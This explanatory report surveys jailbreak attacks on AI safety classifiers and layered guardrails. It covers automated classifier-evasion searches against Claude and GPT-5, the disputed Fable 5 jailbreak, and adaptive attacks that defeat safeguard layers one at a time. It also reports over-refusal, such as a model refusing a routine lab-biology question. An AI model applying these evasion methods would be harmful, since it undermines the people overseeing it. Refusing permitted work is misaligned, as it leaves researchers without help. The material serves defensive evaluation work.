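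According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, Anthropic confirmed that the attack would still have qualified as a universal jailbreak under its bounty rules. Anthropic also confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had beaten its classifiers with so little information. OpenAI confirmed that this was the first automated attack it knew of to beat GPT-5's input classifier without starting from attacks written by people.

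The search targeted only the classifiers. To get past the models' own refusals, the researchers used a simple human-written jailbreak, which UK AISI describes as much easier to develop. The attack on GPT-5 targeted only the input classifier, so it tested one component of OpenAI's safeguards.

The attackers had the advantage of accounts that the companies would not ban, even though the search took 660,000 queries on Claude and 800,000 on GPT-5 and triggered many flags. The method took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company then needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled people with smaller budgets, and the attack does not show that such people could get through. Once the method existed, however, each search cost only a few hundred dollars.

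The result also shows a problem with counting vulnerabilities per query. One universal jailbreak in 660,000 queries is a rate of about 1.5 per million, lower than for any system in Anthropic's comparison, so a successful automated attack would make the classifiers look more secure than a human bounty did. The measure makes some sense for comparing similar groups of people, but not for comparing people with automated attacks.

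Before publication, the institute shared its findings with both companies, which reproduced the attack and developed defences. The institute withheld parts of the method and all of the working attack texts. Davies and colleagues consider the weakness fundamental to classifiers that judge one conversation at a time, so they do not expect retraining alone to fix it.

### Claude Fable 5 and the June 2026 suspension

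Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK institute, private firms and the company's own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in the weeks before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak for hacking.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 concludes that breaking the model's hacking safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". On hacking tests, Fable 5 scored about the same as the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 because the classifiers routed most of the work to Opus 4.8. This is good evidence that the classifiers recognise plainly worded hacking tasks, but it doesn't show how well they detect tasks that an attacker is trying to disguise.

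SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with prompts shortly after its release. Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak. The claim remains disputed and shouldn't count as a measured failure of the classifiers.

A different report had much larger consequences. On 12 June, the US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. The order applied even to foreign nationals in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

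Anthropic's statement that day called the problem a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The company said the government's letter gave no details, but it understood the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In a demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique had uncovered a few minor vulnerabilities that were already publicly known. The company argued that if regulators withdrew models over such findings, no leading developer could release a new one.

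At the end of the month, Anthropic gave a fuller account, saying that the Amazon researchers behind the report had used the technique to find several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

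These comparisons support the claim that the jailbreak gave attackers little new ability, but they don't show whether the classifiers failed at their job. Anthropic later published a list of what the classifiers should block on Fable 5. The list includes developing exploits and generating them automatically, though Anthropic allows much ordinary work on finding and fixing flaws. The demonstration code therefore seems to be something the classifiers were meant to block, even though Anthropic described the episode as routine defensive work. The public description of the technique also comes largely from Anthropic, whose own product was under scrutiny.

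The classifier that Anthropic trained in response blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but Kanwat's experiments with a retrained guard show that this rate may not hold for new variants. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and that Fable 5 returned the next day. At that point, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak for the model.

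The dispute led Anthropic to propose a severity scale for hacking jailbreaks, which it drafted with companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical) and combines four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works on
- how easily someone can turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker can discover it

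A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets an overall rating of 0, whatever its other scores. Amazon's technique would presumably rate at or near 0.

The scale measures danger, which matters most to a government deciding whether to suspend a model, but it is a poor measure of a classifier's robustness. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw from 2021. The jailbreak would have been rated high before anyone knew about the flaw and is rated 0 now that every security scanner detects it, although the classifier would have failed in the same way both times. As other companies' models improve, the same weakness in a classifier can get a lower rating even if nobody fixes it.

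### Safeguards on later models

Claude Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September 2026. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a wider safety margin for hacking, because the model is more capable, and reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This is a weaker claim than Anthropic made about Fable 5 in June, because a jailbreak could be serious without being critical. For example, a universal jailbreak that was hard to use might get a lower rating.

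Anthropic also changed what the classifiers are meant to block. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is most of what Amazon's technique had unlocked on Fable 5. An attacker no longer needs a jailbreak for that task, so a difference in jailbreak counts between the two models would partly reflect the change in policy.

OpenAI's published figures for GPT-6 Astra are mainly the refusal rates described earlier, which measure the model's own training. They don't show how many of the remaining attacks its classifiers would catch. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had extended its classifiers to cover more of the universal jailbreaks that its automated attackers found. It then worked on using context from several conversations to protect Astra.

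OpenAI also checked Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and ran new automated attacks with its latest tools. The value of the new attacks depends on how good OpenAI's automated attackers are. Before November 2025, OpenAI knew of no automated attack that could beat GPT-5's input classifier without human-written examples, yet the classifier was vulnerable.

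## Do several guardrails together protect better than one?

Several guardrails usually stop more attacks than one, but the gain depends on how often they miss the same attacks. If every attack that gets past the first also gets past the second, the second adds only computation and false refusals.

Official advice tends to assume that layers fail separately. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests several independent layers of defence, so that others still work when one fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the benefit depends on independence. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion cases. If they all fail in the same cases, the combined failure rate is still 10%.

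### The arithmetic of two layers

Real guardrails fall somewhere between these extremes. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of attacks that two layers miss, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both layers always miss the same attacks. The share of attacks that get past both is

$$
P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}.
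$$

The first term is the share of attacks that independent layers would both miss. The second is the additional share missed because of correlation, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of layer $i$'s misses. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and the misses are independent, 1% get past both. If $\rho$ is 0.6, $0.01 + 0.6 \times 0.3 \times 0.3$, or 6.4%, get past both. The second layer then stops about a third of the attacks the first one missed, but a developer who multiplied the two miss rates would expect it to stop nine-tenths.

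Different layers' misses can be correlated even when different teams build the layers in different ways, because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Suppose a tenth of all attacks are hard, and each of two layers misses 64% of those and 4% of the rest. Each layer then misses 10% overall. Even if the layers are independent on any given attack, 4.2% of attacks get past both, a correlation of 0.36.

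A low correlation doesn't guarantee that the second layer is useful either. If a strong layer misses 3% of attacks and a weak one misses 72%, the correlation between their misses can't exceed 0.11. It reaches that value when the weak layer catches nothing that the strong one missed.

Correlated errors between layers lower the total rate of false refusals. If two layers each block 1% of harmless requests, together they block 1.99% when their errors are independent and about 1.4% when the correlation is 0.6. Layers that miss different attacks also tend to block different harmless requests, so combining them adds more false refusals. To keep the total constant when adding a layer, a developer has to raise the thresholds, and each layer then misses more attacks.

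### Combinations against fixed attacks

Combining guardrails works well against attacks that don't adapt. Xin and colleagues' results suggest this, since nearly every known attack was caught by at least one filter. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, measured the gain from particular combinations. They used five jailbreak methods against two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, with 100 harmful goals and 5 to 80 queries per goal. The attacker saw only the text of the replies.

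The table gives the average reduction in attack success. The last column shows how much the guardrails lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions. A language model judged that quality using answers from three other models.

| Guardrails | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard on the exchange | 67.0% | −4.1% |
| WildGuard on the exchange | 70.8% | −6.8% |
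| Both on the exchange | 83.7% | −7.4% |
| Both, plus two more guard models on the exchange | 87.6% | −9.1% |
| Prompt Guard and a 20-billion-parameter guard on the input | 82.3% | −7.0% |
| Those two on the input, Llama Guard and WildGuard on the exchange | 94.6% | −7.8% |

Llama Guard alone left 33% of the original attack success, and WildGuard alone left 29%. If the two failed independently, together they would leave just under 10%, but they left about 16%. This comparison is rough because each figure is an average over five attack methods. Adding two more guard models on the exchange removed only another four percentage points. Adding the two input guards to the original pair instead cut the remaining attack success by two-thirds, to about 5%.

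All four guards together worked about as well on newer small models, reducing attack success by 92% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They also blocked 7% to 8% of 250 harmless prompts written to sound dangerous. Without guardrails, both models accepted all 250. A lighter pair, Prompt Guard and WildGuard on the input, blocked only 1.2% of these prompts and reduced attack success by 90% on GPT-5.4-mini and 85% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

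Luo and Han chose the attacks for their success against undefended models, so the results mainly indicate protection against people who copy published jailbreaks.

### Seven safeguards against an adaptive attacker

In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested combinations of guardrails against an adaptive attacker. Their main experiment covered seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an old open model. One of them, a guard model, cut attack success from 74% to 3%. They repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B, another old open model, which refuses far more readily than Vicuna-7B.

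The genetic search tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request. A second attacker, a language model that rewrote its prompts after reading the replies, tried a median of 24. The table gives the results on Vicuna. The last column covers 100 harmless prompts, each matched to one of the harmful requests, and includes refusals by Vicuna itself.

| Safeguard | How it works | Success of genetic search | Success of rewriting attacker | Harmless prompts refused |
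|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks improbable-looking text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks text with unusual surface statistics | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activations from an early layer of the model | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations from a middle layer | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds instructions that make refusal more likely | 75% | 7% | 39% |
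| Perturbation aggregator | Runs altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | Judges the prompt and the reply | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Which safeguard works best depends on the attack. The guard model stopped nearly all of the genetic search's attacks but barely improved on Vicuna's own refusals against the rewriting attacker, which disguised requests as harmless. The refusal-priming prompt did nothing against the genetic search but cut the rewriting attacker's success by about two-thirds. These results support combining the two, although the priming prompt alone led Vicuna to refuse 39% of harmless prompts.

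Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions about combinations:

- If the attacker can write a different prompt for each safeguard, do the same harmful requests succeed against both?
- Do two safeguards miss the same prompt?
- How often does an attack get through the assembled system?

Two filters that each fail on a harmful request when tested separately might still block it when used together. For example, an attacker might use one prompt to get instructions for a poison past the first filter and a different prompt to get them past the second, but each filter would block the prompt that got past the other.

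To interpret the first set of correlations, Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how much agreement the attack produces by itself. They ran the genetic search repeatedly against Vicuna without any safeguard and compared which requests succeeded each time. The average correlation between two runs was 0.62, largely because some requests are easier to get answered than others.

No pair of safeguards could be distinguished from that control. The correlations for the 15 pairs without the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Five exceeded 0.62, but by at most 0.026, far less than the measurement uncertainty. The difficulty of the requests accounted for 71% of the average correlation.

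This doesn't show that the safeguards are independent or that their designs share a weakness, because five of the seven left the genetic search's success almost unchanged. Attacking two ineffective safeguards is much like attacking the undefended model twice, so their correlation should be near the control's. The pairs that include the guard model had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11, which mostly reflect how rarely the guard failed rather than diversity between the safeguards. The guard's correlation with the likelihood filter was 0.11, the maximum possible for their miss rates, so the filter added practically no protection.

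Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same 800 prompts from the genetic search through every safeguard. The guard model blocked 786, the middle-layer probe 30, the token-anomaly filter 7, and the likelihood filter and early-layer probe none. The outcomes for these last two had a correlation of 1.0, because Vicuna's own reply came through unchanged every time. A researcher who hadn't also run the prompts without a safeguard might have concluded that the two share a weakness.

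The final test ran the genetic search against several safeguards working together. The table compares the results with a prediction based on tests of each safeguard alone. In that prediction, a request counts as broken only if it succeeded against every safeguard in those separate tests.

| Combination | Success against the assembled system | Predicted from separate tests | Success against its best single safeguard |
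|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| All except the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly filter and aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. Together, the six safeguards other than the guard model did somewhat better than the aggregator, the best of the six, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. With all seven in place, too few attacks succeeded for a useful comparison.

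Predictions from separate tests were too optimistic for every combination that failed often enough to measure. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to interactions between the safeguards, but chance explains much of it, because the calculation counts an attack's random failures as protection. According to the formula above, an attack that succeeds 74% of the time, with a correlation of 0.62 between runs, would break the same request in both of two runs 67% of the time. Combining two runs would therefore predict a drop from 74% to 67% even with no safeguard, about the same as the predictions for the two probes.

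Interactions between the safeguards clearly did increase false refusals. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven safeguards separately on 100 harmless prompts, at least one led to a refusal on 60 of them. The full system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. Two of the safeguards change what the main model reads or how its answer is chosen, so together they can produce refusals that neither causes alone. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts chosen to provoke false refusals, the system refused 398.

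Compared with the guard model alone, the full stack cut the genetic search's success rate from 3% to 2% but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 26% to 83%, too many for a commercial product. A fairer test would have used higher thresholds or left out the safeguards that added no protection.

The results on Llama-2 were similar where enough attacks succeeded to compare. The genetic search succeeded about 15% of the time without safeguards. Against the six safeguards other than the guard model combined, it succeeded 6.3% of the time. The predicted rate was 1.3%, and the rate against the best of the six alone was 5.3%. All seven safeguards together stopped all 300 attempts, while the guard model alone let through 1.3%.

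The Llama-2 results also show that counting blocked prompts can exaggerate how much protection a guardrail adds. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts (64%), but the model would have refused nearly all of those anyway.

### Layers that read different things

The best evidence that layers can complement each other comes from Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two text classifiers of different sizes, using about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to get help with weapons. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger text classifier's scores than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other.

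The team then combined classifiers in pairs by averaging their raw scores,

$$
z = \alpha z_1 + (1-\alpha) z_2.
$$

The probe and the larger text classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly. The team set every single classifier and every pair to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, so the gain didn't come from refusing more of them. When two classifiers make different mistakes, averaging cancels some of the errors, and the system can use a stricter threshold without refusing more harmless requests.

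Different training data can hardly explain why the probe makes different errors from the text classifiers, because it was trained on about a quarter of their training examples, with labels from another text classifier. The difference in their inputs is a more likely reason.

The test has two weaknesses. First, the team chose each weight $\alpha$ using the test data, though equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the larger classifier. Second, the attackers were presumably trying to beat text classifiers, which would favour a probe that nobody had yet attacked. The later bounty results for a system that combined the two are too sparse to settle the question.

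Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes did much worse than Anthropic's, possibly because each read a single layer of a small model. Anthropic's probe read every layer, and versions that read fewer let through more attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed's early-layer probe also partly detected topic rather than harm, since it distinguished two collections of harmless text better than it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. More importantly, their attacker searched for prompts that each probe would accept, while Anthropic tested its probe on recorded attacks, which could not adapt.

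*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern at Google DeepMind. The study tested how well probes and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model prompted as a classifier, recognised requests for help with cyberattacks. The chosen probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Flash (2.4% against 8.7%) but more of the requests that another model had disguised (42% against 21%). A cascade that used the probe alone when its score was very high or very low, and passed the 8% of cases in between to Flash, had a lower overall error rate than either classifier alone. The uncertainty was large, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

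How much protection a cascade can add depends on how it combines its classifiers. In the simplest kind, the second classifier checks only the messages that the first flags and makes the final decision, so a message is blocked only if both flag it. This saves computation and may reduce false refusals, but it can't stop an attack that the second classifier would miss. To catch more attacks than the second classifier alone, the system has to use the first one's score in the final decision. DeepMind's system does this by letting the probe block some messages itself, and Anthropic's does it by averaging the scores.

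*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) supports the idea that different mechanisms matter more than different suppliers. Yang tested safeguards that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action such as deleting a database. The test used 560 actions that should have been blocked, and no attacker adapted to the safeguards. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions and together missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. A set of 174 fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of those judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence.

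Yang converts these figures into an equivalent number of independent layers,

$$
n = \frac{\ln P(\text{both miss})}{\ln \sqrt{p_1 p_2}}.
$$

The two Claude judges were worth about 1.3 layers, while the rules and a judge were worth about two. Judges from different companies did little better than judges from the same one. When Yang counted only outright blocks as successes, a DeepSeek judge's misses still correlated at 0.40 to 0.50 with those of the OpenAI and Anthropic judges, so buying a second guard from another company may add much less than you would expect from its separate test score.

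Improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the stack either. Yang added rules for cloud computing that cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth. The new rules caught none of the actions that any combination of three judges had let through, because the judges already caught nearly everything the new rules did.

Fixed rules are not a general solution, because a different mechanism helps only if it can recognise the attack. The rules missed 53% of 87 actions from areas they weren't designed for, and Yang warns that anyone who knows the rules could word a harmful action to avoid them all. On dangerous code from another research team, every safeguard missed most cases, and the rules and judges were also noticeably less independent of each other.

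### Attacking one layer at a time

An attacker may be able to defeat layers of guardrails separately even if they have different weaknesses. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues built a pipeline with input and output classifiers. Attacking it stage by stage, using only queries, raised the success rate on requests for help with catastrophic harm from 0% to 71%. An attack developed without access to the target pipeline still succeeded 33% of the time.

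Layered guardrails are harder to beat when the attacker can't tell which layer blocked an attempt. Suppose one candidate prompt in 100 gets past each of two independent classifiers. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed needs about 10,000 tries on average to find a prompt that passes both. If knowing which classifier blocked each attempt lets the attacker find a way past each one separately and combine the two, about 200 tries are enough. In practice, a change that gets a prompt past one classifier may cause the other to block it, so the saving would often be smaller.

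Developers can make it harder to tell which layer blocked a request by returning the same message for all of them, but this also makes it harder for honest programmers to find out why their software stopped working. If a reply stops halfway through, the user can still tell that the prompt passed the initial check and that a later layer blocked the reply. Averaging several scores into one verdict may help more, because the attacker doesn't get a separate result from each classifier.

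The problem extends beyond research prototypes, since the UK institute's attack on GPT-5 also handled the input classifier and the model's own refusals separately.

### From small models to frontier systems

The exact correlations from Vicuna and Llama-2 probably don't apply to frontier systems. Most of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards were lightweight filters that had little effect under attack, whereas the leading companies use classifiers trained on large datasets about specific dangers. The experiment also covered only single-message jailbreaks. Luo and Han avoided the most capable proprietary models partly because attacks almost never succeeded in pilot runs, which left too few successes for added guardrails to reduce.

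The warning against multiplying separate success rates still applies to models of any size, because requests differ in difficulty on any system and attackers can adjust to the whole combination. Developers therefore have to attack the assembled system and measure its false refusals directly. Layers that change the prompt or the main model's instructions need particular care because they can affect how the other layers behave.

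The correlation between guardrails' misses matters most when each guardrail is strong, but that is also when it is hardest to measure. If two layers each miss 1% of attacks and their misses are independent, both should miss about one attack in 10,000. A modest correlation of 0.09 would raise that to about ten in 10,000, and a test of a few hundred attacks would almost certainly fail to detect the difference. Red-teaming programmes send far more queries than that, but many are variations on the same idea. Companies could learn more from each attempt by running every layer during tests, even after one has blocked the message, and recording every verdict.

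## How many legitimate requests do guardrails block?

How many legitimate requests a guardrail blocks depends on its threshold. Plotting the share of attacks caught (vertical axis) against the share of legitimate requests blocked (horizontal axis) at each threshold gives a curve. At the highest threshold the classifier blocks nothing, so the curve starts in the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, both shares rise until the classifier blocks everything, in the top right corner. A good classifier's curve climbs steeply at the left edge and then flattens out, while random guessing gives a straight diagonal line.

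Products have to work near the left edge of the ROC curve, where few harmless requests are blocked, since few people would use a chatbot that refused one ordinary request in ten. Yet researchers often summarise a classifier by the area under the whole curve (AUROC), which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found that a classifier can have a large area and still detect attacks poorly at the left edge. The study ran 12 families of published jailbreaks, without adapting them, through four detectors that read a model's internal activity. On Llama 3 8B, a detector called MTK had an average area of 0.96. It caught 74% of the attacks when its threshold was set to flag 5% of real users' harmless prompts, but only 17% when set to flag 1%.

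Guard models' detection rates fall in the same way. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) collected 344 harmful requests that the open model Gemma 4 31B refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. A guard matters most on such requests, because the model's own refusals don't stop them. Karne set each guard's threshold to flag a given share of harmless prompts from WildChat, and the table shows the share of the 344 requests that the guard caught at that threshold.

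| Guard model | 0.1% flagged | 1% flagged | 5% flagged | 10% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 13% | 49% | 77% | 89% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0% | 29% | 70% | 75% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2% | 7% | 15% | 21% |

With some guards, an operator can barely choose a point on the curve. gpt-oss-safeguard's scores cluster so close to the maximum that Karne's 1% threshold was within a hundred-millionth of it. At that threshold, 17% to 25% of verdicts changed from one run to the next.

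### Rare attacks, many harmless requests

Suppose a service handles 100 million exchanges, of which 100 are real attacks, and its filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.05% of everything else. The filter stops 95 attacks and blocks about 50,000 legitimate requests. If $\pi$ is the share of exchanges that are attacks, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false refusal rate, the probability that a blocked exchange is an attack is

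$$
P(\text{attack} \mid \text{blocked}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{95}{95 + 50{,}000} \approx 0.19\%.
$$

The false refusal rate would have to fall to about one in a million, roughly 500 times lower, for half of the blocked exchanges to be attacks. Detecting more attacks would hardly help, since catching every one would add only five to the 95 already blocked.

Test sets hide this problem because attacks make up a far larger share of them than of real traffic. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that 99% of the prompts its guard flagged in an over-refusal test were harmful, even though the guard also flagged 9% of the harmless prompts. This is possible only if the test had about ten harmful prompts for every harmless one. If one request in a million were an attack, the same guard would block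 more than 90,000 legitimate requests for every attack it caught.

Whether 50,000 false refusals are too many depends on how much harm the 95 blocked attacks would have caused. A developer worried about chemical weapons might accept 526 false refusals per blocked attack, while one worried about offensive jokes probably wouldn't.

False refusals also fall unevenly on users, because classifiers mostly block text close to their forbidden topics. If all 50,000 fell within a subject that made up 1% of the traffic, 5% of requests on that subject would be wrongly refused. If they were instead spread randomly across all requests, someone who sent 1,000 would have a 39% chance of at least one refusal.

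### Anthropic's production figures

Anthropic has published several figures from real traffic, but they measure different things. Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons classifiers on 5,000 conversations from free and paying users of Claude.ai. The model with classifiers refused about 19 more conversations than the same model without them, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. Classifiers built by the same method to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic.

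Cunningham and colleagues' probe system flagged 0.05% of queries in its background trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. They contrast this with a figure of 0.38% from 2025, which they call a refusal rate, although it was an increase in refusals. But their comparison table lists only 0.073% for the previous generation.

Cunningham and colleagues don't explain the gap, but the two figures evidently describe different systems. The 0.073% rate is for the paired input and output classifiers on Claude Sonnet 3.7, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Sharma and colleagues had allowed their system to refuse up to 5% of single-message WildChat requests. The units also differ, and a rate per conversation will usually be higher than a rate per query because a conversation can contain several queries.

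The fairer comparison is therefore probably between 0.073% and 0.05%, a fall of about a third instead of nearly nine-tenths. The two designs in between flagged less than either, at 0.038% for the single exchange classifier and 0.036% for the cascade. The probe system's main advantages over those two are that it uses less compute and may be more robust.

A flag rate includes correctly blocked attacks as well as false refusals. Suppose the flag rate is 0.05%, 0.02% of queries break the rules, and the classifier catches 95% of those. Correct blocks then make up 0.019 percentage points of the flag rate, and false refusals about 0.031. Finding the real split requires labeling a sample of the blocked messages.

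The labeller also has to decide what counts as a mistake. Anthropic intends the Fable 5 classifiers to block penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. As a safety margin, the classifiers also block a large fraction of lower-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. A labeller who applies the company's rules would count refusing a penetration test as correct, while one who asks whether the user had a legitimate purpose would count it as a false refusal.

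### The same threshold on different text

Any false refusal rate depends on the harmless text used to measure it. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and applied the same thresholds to ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users. The MTK detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the main model. This is partly because the detector's reference examples of harmless text included Dolly prompts, so Dolly prompts got unusually low scores.

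Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false positive rate back to about 5%, but it also reduced the share of attacks caught. On Llama 2 7B, MTK caught 96.5% of attacks with the Dolly threshold but flagged 23.6% of harmless ToxicChat prompts. With the corrected threshold, it caught 57% of attacks.

The share of prompts a guard flags can differ even between two collections of real conversations. When Karne set each guard and probe to flag 1% of WildChat, they flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat, another public collection of chatbot logs. When he reset the thresholds to flag 1% of LMSYS-Chat, WildGuard missed 258 of the 344 softly worded requests, up from 177, and Qwen3Guard missed 330, up from 245.

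False alarm rates can be much higher when the type of task changes. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a text-similarity guardrail on the replies of AI agents. Its threshold produced no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models. On new request templates and source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. Chance can't explain the increase to 69, because zero false alarms in 192 cases would be very unlikely if the true rate were above about 2%.

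Over-refusal benchmarks test classifiers on the kind of harmless text they are most likely to misclassify. OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. Sharma and colleagues used both OR-Bench and WildChat to set their thresholds, allowing refusals to rise by up to 5 percentage points on OR-Bench and up to 0.5 points on longer WildChat conversations.

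A classifier that rarely flags one kind of harmless but alarming text may still flag another kind often. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), researchers set a probe's threshold using harmless prompts that sounded alarming. The probe then flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, while the main models themselves refused 4% of them.

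Adding such benchmarks to the training data can make a guard miss more harmful requests. Karne first retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 harmful requests and ordinary chat. Its false-alarm rate fell from 1.4% to 0.6% on ordinary prompts but rose from 0.4% to 13.7% on XSTest. Adding 1,350 harmless OR-Bench prompts lowered the XSTest rate to 9.6%, but among softly worded harmful requests that Gemma would answer, the share the guard caught fell from 42% to 4%. OR-Bench prompts are mostly indirect, so the guard had apparently learned to treat indirect wording as safe.

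Karne got better results by rewriting both harmful and harmless requests at three levels of directness, so that wording no longer predicted the label. The retrained guard caught 89% of the softly worded harmful requests and flagged 1.1% of indirect harmless prompts, though it still flagged 9.4% of XSTest. Adding harmless requests with alarming words and penalizing changes to the guard's original scores on harmless text lowered that to 4.8%, but the guard then caught fewer harmful requests phrased persuasively.

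### Comparing results from different operating points

Published defences operate at very different false refusal rates, so their attack success rates are hard to compare.

| System | Harmless text | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, bounty prototype | Claude.ai traffic | about 44% |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed, guard model | Prompts matched to harmful requests | 26%, including the main model's refusals |
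| Xin and colleagues, o3 as a filter | Prompts matched to harmful requests | 14% |
| Chen and colleagues, web detector | Clean web pages | about 7% |
| Karne, guards and probes | WildChat | 1% |
| Cunningham and colleagues, exchange classifiers | WildChat | 0.1% |

A guard that blocks 14% of prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones might block very few ordinary messages, so these figures can't be used to rank the systems by strictness. The false refusal rate still matters for interpreting attack results, because a result at 15% is weak evidence of how the same classifier would perform at 0.1%. Qwen3Guard caught three-quarters of Karne's softly worded requests at a false refusal rate of 10% and none at 0.1%.

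Better training can reduce both refusals and successful attacks. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the bounty participants' prompts, the later classifiers with the 1.74% refusal rate let through fewer successful attacks than the prototype with the 44% rate. But the participants hadn't designed those prompts to beat the later classifiers, so an adaptive attacker might have reversed the result.

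### Biologists, security workers and developers

False positives mostly affect people who work in the fields that classifiers cover. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, because refining the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The company argues that beneficial and dangerous biology are often hard to tell apart. For example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

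In Anthropic's tests, the August 2026 update reduced biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead, by about 85%. Because this figure is relative, it doesn't show how many legitimate questions the classifier still flagged. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

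Biologists have also complained about less restricted models. Constantinides and Quick (2026), in *Asking open models about molecular biology*, asked several models how a common laboratory treatment breaks open human cells in patient samples, which makes the microbes easier to study. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered, and Quick graded the best answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro above Opus 5's. They also report that Opus behaved erratically, refusing a basic question about DNA structure in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

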